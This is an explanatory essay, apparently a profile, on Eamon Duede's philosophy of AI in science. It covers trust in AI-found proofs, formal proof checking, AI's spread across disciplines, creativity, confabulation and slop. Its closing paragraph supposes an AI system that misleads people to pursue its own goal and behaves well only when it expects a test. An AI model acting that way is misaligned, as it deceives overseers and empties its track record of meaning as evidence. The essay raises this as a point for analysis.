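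The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows roughly as n log log n / √(log n). This is a shrinking fraction of n, so it eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker limit on the running time.

On Duede and Davey's account, someone who believes the result because OpenAI's models have been right before has inductive support for it. Someone who relies on the Lean check can have a priori knowledge, even without knowing how the AI found the algorithm. The check covers only the weaker limit, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. For the better limit, mathematicians have to rely on the argument in the paper.

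They soon had other ways to check the refutation. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) reported another a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. A proof checker is most valuable when no simpler proof is available.

### Did the computer prove the right theorem?

A checker can approve every step of a proof whose formal statement does not mean what people think it means. Simon DeDeo, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, and Duede examine this problem in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026). They say that a formal proof corresponds to an ordinary written proof only if it adequately represents the intended theorem and tracks the steps of the original argument.

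Their example of a failure of representation is an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a law about prime numbers, in a system called Isabelle. The definition of "prime" was wrong, and no number satisfied it. The proof was valid, but only because any statement is true of all the members of an empty set.

DeDeo and Duede illustrate tracking with a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. The proof starts by assuming that N is the largest prime, then multiplies all the whole numbers up to N and adds one. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so it is supposedly a larger prime. That last step is wrong, because if N is 5, the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean can prove that there is no largest prime, but that does not make this argument correct.

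Mathematicians look for representation errors by testing definitions on examples. Checking whether 7 counted as prime would have exposed the mistake in Isabelle. Such tests can miss unusual errors, so DeDeo and Duede conclude that the evidence for correspondence is partly empirical. They think a formal proof's history also helps, because a person who translates an argument step by step knows where each part came from. That evidence is weaker when AI writes the formal proof.

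The same concern arose over the AI proofs of October 2026. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) includes the warning that Lean might verify a different theorem from the one intended. Claims about running time are especially awkward because even the obvious fact that a computer can do a few simple operations quickly can be very complicated to formalize, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026).

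Szeider checked the Lean statement in the Exponential Time Hypothesis case and reported on October 27, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker limit. He also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main result tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

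The tracking problem does little to weaken the argument Duede makes with Davey. People need a correct proof to know that a theorem is true, but that proof can take a different route from the published one. The representation problem is more serious because the checker establishes only the formal statement, and people must also know that this statement expresses the theorem they care about.

Duede and Davey could answer, as they did about testing computers, that tests help mathematicians understand a definition but are not premises in the proof. This answer is convincing when someone can read the formal statement and all the definitions behind it. In a large library, those definitions may depend on so many others that nobody has read them all, and people trust the definitions because they have passed tests. Knowledge of the theorem then rests partly on a track record, the kind of support Duede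 and Davey wanted the checker to replace.

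## What does Duede think AI is doing to science?

Besides considering whether an individual scientist should trust an AI system, Duede has asked what happens to whole disciplines when their members adopt AI. He thinks AI will let researchers solve problems that were out of reach, but that it may also weaken the expertise and curiosity that disciplines have depended on.

### How far has AI spread?

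In *Oil & Water?* (2024), Duede, William Dolan, André Bauer, Ian Foster and Karim Lakhani traced AI through about 77 million papers in 20 fields, published from 1985 to 2022. They counted a paper as "AI-engaged" if its abstract contained at least one term from a list of words that indicate work on or with AI. They built the list in three rounds, starting with a few obvious terms such as "machine learning." In each round, a program found the ten words that AI papers use most similarly to each term, and specialists at Chicago, Harvard and Argonne then removed misleading terms and added others. They left out "ML," for instance, because it can also mean milliliter.

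Nearly 9% of the papers from 2022 met this standard. Engagement with AI had grown in every field since 1985, and by 1,293% overall. The team calls this thirteenfold, although it is closer to fourteenfold.

To check whether a few new journals had published most of this work while the rest of a field ignored it, the team calculated how unevenly AI papers were spread across each field's journals and conferences. They used the Gini coefficient, G, which economists use to measure income inequality, and defined "ubiquity" as 1 − G. A field with four journals has a ubiquity of 1 if AI papers make up 2% of each journal, and 0.25 if they make up 8% of one journal and none of the other three. Ubiquity rose rapidly in every field in the last decade of the data. But it averaged only 0.15 over all fields and years, so for most of the period AI work was concentrated in a small part of each field.

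The team also measured how closely AI papers resembled other papers in their field. As in the study of physical distance, they represented titles and abstracts as numbers, then compared the averages for the two groups. Similarity fell in 16 of the 20 fields, with the largest drop in environmental science (12.7%), and rose slightly in art, linguistics, philosophy and psychology. In agricultural and food sciences, AI papers became 58% more similar to AI papers in computer science. In philosophy they became 19% less similar, perhaps because philosophers write about AI as a philosophical subject.

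AI also tended to be more widespread in fields whose AI papers differed more from their other papers. Duede and colleagues concluded that AI work was spreading through the disciplines without mixing well, like oil in water.

There is strong evidence that AI spread across fields, but weaker evidence that AI papers grew apart from other papers in the same field. A field's AI papers and its other papers still had an average similarity of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. The team's statistical model accounts for lasting differences between fields, but not for trends that all fields share. Over these decades, AI became more widespread and its vocabulary became more technical, so the spread and the separation could have increased together without being otherwise connected.

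The study examined wording but not citations or collaborations. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) supports the study's conclusion with evidence of that kind from one field. It reports that neuroscientists who work on AI form a distinct group in the field's collaboration network and publish in a small set of journals.

The data for *Oil & Water?* end in 2022, before LLMs were widely used. A search of abstracts would also miss much of what researchers do with AI now, since someone who uses an LLM to write code may not mention it in the abstract. The team acknowledges that the method also cannot distinguish papers that use AI from papers that develop or criticize it.

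*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Hao and colleagues and by Qian and Wang, as evidence that AI adoption narrows the range of research while speeding up work on established topics. If that is right, the narrowing is bad for discovery under Duede and Evans's own theory, in which discovery depends on fields staying different enough that work in one can surprise researchers in another.

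### Whose creativity solves the problem?

In *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025), Duede considers what happens to a discipline's expertise when AI solves the discipline's problems. He defines disciplinary creativity as the creative use of a discipline's own expertise to solve a problem that its experts value. He doesn't define creativity itself, but notes that philosophers generally agree it excludes guessing, luck and mechanically trying every possibility.

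One of his examples is adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss paired 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101, for a total of 5,050. A computer can get the same answer by adding the numbers one at a time, without using the pattern, but only Gauss's method is creative.

An approach can also be creative without using the discipline's expertise. Duede imagines a group of physicists who design a working vaccine using only ideas from statistical mechanics. Immunologists would value the vaccine, even though the physicists would have made it without using what immunologists know.

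He thinks computers can extend disciplinary creativity, as they did in Appel and Haken's proof of the Four Color Theorem, where a computer carried out a strategy that mathematicians had devised. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement from a finite list. To find the list, they gave each point in a diagram of the map a number, like an electric charge, and moved the charge around by fixed rules until it collected in certain arrangements. A computer then checked that none of these could appear in a smallest counterexample to the theorem. Since every map contains one of them, there is no smallest counterexample, and so no counterexample.

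Duede's example of displacement is the record set of 512 points with no three in a line, which mathematicians call a cap set. Researchers gave an unfinished program to an LLM trained to write code. The LLM wrote the missing part, a rule that ranked points by how desirable they were to include. Another program checked whether the resulting set was a cap set and scored it by size. The researchers' system then gave the LLM high-scoring programs as examples to improve on, and repeated the cycle about a million times.

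Nobody had trained this LLM specifically in mathematics, and Duede says that only the scoring program contained any knowledge of the problem. The same system has worked on quite different mathematical problems. He concludes that the approach may have been creative, perhaps as engineering, but did not use mathematical creativity.

This probably understates the mathematics involved. The unfinished program built a cap set by ranking points, and someone had to decide that this was a good approach. One of the researchers, Jordan Ellenberg, is a mathematician known for work on cap sets. What counts as part of a discipline can also change. If mathematics students learn to set up these searches, doing it well may become a mathematical skill, although a method that works on almost any problem will always depend less on the details of each one.

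Duede compares the change to the invention of writing, which Socrates feared would weaken memory. Writing replaced some remembering, but it also preserved Socrates's ideas for people who never met him. Similarly, AI may greatly increase the number of problems people can solve while reducing the role of disciplinary expertise.

Duede adds that this could diminish the value of scientific work, but he does not explain how. One possible reason is that mathematicians learn reusable methods by struggling with a proof, and may learn less when a search supplies the answer. The cap set search is not a clear example of this, because it produced a human-readable program as well as a set of points.

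### Control without understanding

Duede and Evans discuss a broader loss in "After science," an essay published in *Science* in November 2025. The essay begins with a Ted Chiang story, written as a journal editorial, in which nobody has submitted original research for 25 years. In the story, "metahumans" have taken research beyond what ordinary people can follow, leaving human scientists to interpret their results.

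Duede wrote on Bluesky that the essay is about "science after science," a period when people may be able to control nature better than they understand it. He attributed the threat to AI's "predictive dominance" and wrote of a struggle to sustain curiosity and understanding.

People have often had to understand a natural process before they could predict or control it, so the demand for useful results has also supported research into causes. If a network could reliably identify which molecules will work as drugs, a company could sell the drugs without knowing why they work, and would have less reason to pay for research to find out. For curiosity-driven research to survive in those conditions, universities and funders will have to support it deliberately.

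People have learned to control things before they understood them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. But scientists kept looking for an explanation, and people could understand the one they found. The future that Duede and Evans describe would be worse if control normally came before understanding, or if the explanations were too complicated for anyone to follow.

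This is in some tension with Duede's earlier optimism about opaque networks. In the knot study, mathematicians got a clue from a network and kept working until they had a proof they understood. His argument that opacity was harmless there depends on that further work. Researchers who can already make the predictions they need may not do it.

They are also unlikely to give up AI to protect their understanding. *Scientific slop*, an article about genomics, argues that people have successfully restrained a technology only when a substitute existed, when competitors had little to gain by using it anyway, or when regulators could control a single point of access. AI meets none of these conditions.

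Evans has been exploring AI that would help people discover things together. In the University of Chicago podcast episode *Are we making AI too human*, he described trying to build an "AI anthropologist" that would sit in on lab meetings, notice what people were reading and perhaps suggest who could use which information. It might find the outsider who, in his and Duede's theory of discovery, holds the missing idea. The episode also covers whether "cognitive aliens," AI systems that do not think like people, could make breakthroughs that people would miss. Such systems might widen the search for ideas but produce ideas that are harder to understand.

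Other writers are more hopeful about collaboration. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) assigns curiosity, intuition and moral judgment to people, and speed, scale and searching huge sets of possibilities to machines. It warns against producing papers that nobody understands, but its response is to reform scientific institutions while continuing to develop AI scientists. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) goes further and describes AI as a new participant in science. Human limits now shape scientific practice, including the length of papers and the division into disciplines, and AI systems would not share those limits. People would still set social goals and help interpret the results.

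Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, propose turning curiosity, surprise and understanding into goals that a computer can pursue. A curious machine might solve the problem if science only needs someone or something to keep asking good questions. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) argues that such a machine would not be enough, because an essential aim of science is lasting, shared human understanding in the service of human ends. On that view, people should lead research even if AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient. They can use AI at any stage where it does not erode human understanding or direction.

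AI systems already do work once done only by people, such as generating hypotheses, running analyses and writing papers. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* cites recent results suggesting that they may come to do this work better and faster than people. If so, people may no longer be the only source of good judgment about what to try next. A laboratory could become very efficient by relying on AI while its staff understood less and less.

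### Useful errors and slop

Duede is more positive about false statements and mass-produced content, two things people often dislike in LLMs. In *Confabulation* (2024), Peiqi Sui, Duede, Sophie Wu and Richard Jean So found that false outputs, which they call confabulations, were more story-like and coherent than true ones, and argued that this can be valuable. In *Critical Confabulation* (2025), Sui, Duede, So and Hoyt Long tested a possible use, suggesting what might fill gaps in the records of Black history. They built timelines for 156 little-known people, hid one event at a time and asked models to reconstruct it. An answer counted as right if a program rated it similar enough to the real event. Most models got less than half right, and the best result was 59.7%. But a real gap has no hidden answer to check against, so a wrong but plausible guess could be accepted as history. The team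 wants models to offer several possibilities, limited by the evidence, for scholars to judge. *Why Slop Matters* (2026), by Cody Kommers, Duede, Julia Gordon, Ari Holtzman, Tess McNulty, Spencer Stewart, Lindsay Thomas, So and Long, defends the study of "slop," AI content that looks competent but lacks substance. They argue, without new measurements, that slop meets demand for content too specialized to be worth a person's time, and that people can find meaning in it, as they did in popular art that critics once dismissed as kitsch. But content that is useful to one person can waste the time of others who have to sort through it.

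That harm is especially serious in science, where other researchers may build on a paper that only looks sound. Kommers and colleagues note that scientists can use slop to publish a stream of minor advances. *Science or Slop?* (2026) adapts their idea of "superficial competence" to measure the problem. It matches AI-generated papers with human-written ones on similar research problems and counts six kinds of flaw, including sections that no other part of the paper refers to.

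### The Sloan project

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has given Duede $250,000 to study how AI is changing what different disciplines accept as good research. In his description in Daily Nous' *Philosopher-Led Project on AI and Evolving Norms of Inquiry*, he asks whether general-purpose AI will enrich the disciplines or wear away their differences by making their methods more alike. The foundation's grant record lists two workshops and a case study of AI in formal mathematics, where people write proofs that a computer can check. The case study will look at standards of proof, collaboration and how mathematicians decide which problems are worth solving.

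Duede had raised a similar question while at Harvard, in a working group he organized with David Krakauer and Jacob Foster at the Santa Fe Institute, which Krakauer leads. The three organizers objected to the usual approach of training researchers everywhere to use AI, because some disciplines would have to change their standards or questions to fit the technology. They wanted to ask how AI could adapt to the disciplines, and to aim for the amount of AI that suits each field instead of the maximum.

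Formal mathematics is a sensible place to look for early changes, because AI systems can already write formal proofs. It is less useful as a guide to other disciplines, because historians and ecologists have no equivalent of a proof checker, which shows clearly whether a proof is valid. They may disagree about whether an AI system has done good work, so the workshops will have to cover problems that the case study cannot.

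At least one paper has come out of the grant so far, a study of historical archives by Sui and colleagues, who also acknowledge a "Humanistic AI" grant from the Neubauer Collegium. DeDeo and Duede's 2026 paper on whether formal proofs match written ones is closer to the planned case study.

### Where does Duede stand on AI risk?

The main danger described in this work is that people will lose understanding and expertise, or that disciplines will become too alike. The papers on AI's spread, disciplinary creativity, historical archives and slop do not discuss alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. Neither do the posts on Duede's Bluesky feed from December 2024 to November 2025, most of which are about research, academic jobs and science funding. He may have addressed these risks elsewhere, and their absence here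 does not mean that he thinks they are unimportant.

His arguments about trust are still relevant to alignment. They deal with systems that make mistakes, but an AI system might also mislead people to pursue its own goal. A good track record would then be even weaker evidence, because the system might behave well only when it expected a test. A proof checker would still work, since a false step fails the check whatever the system's reason for writing it. Most sciences have no such checker, so people have to rely on their own understanding to notice that something is wrong.
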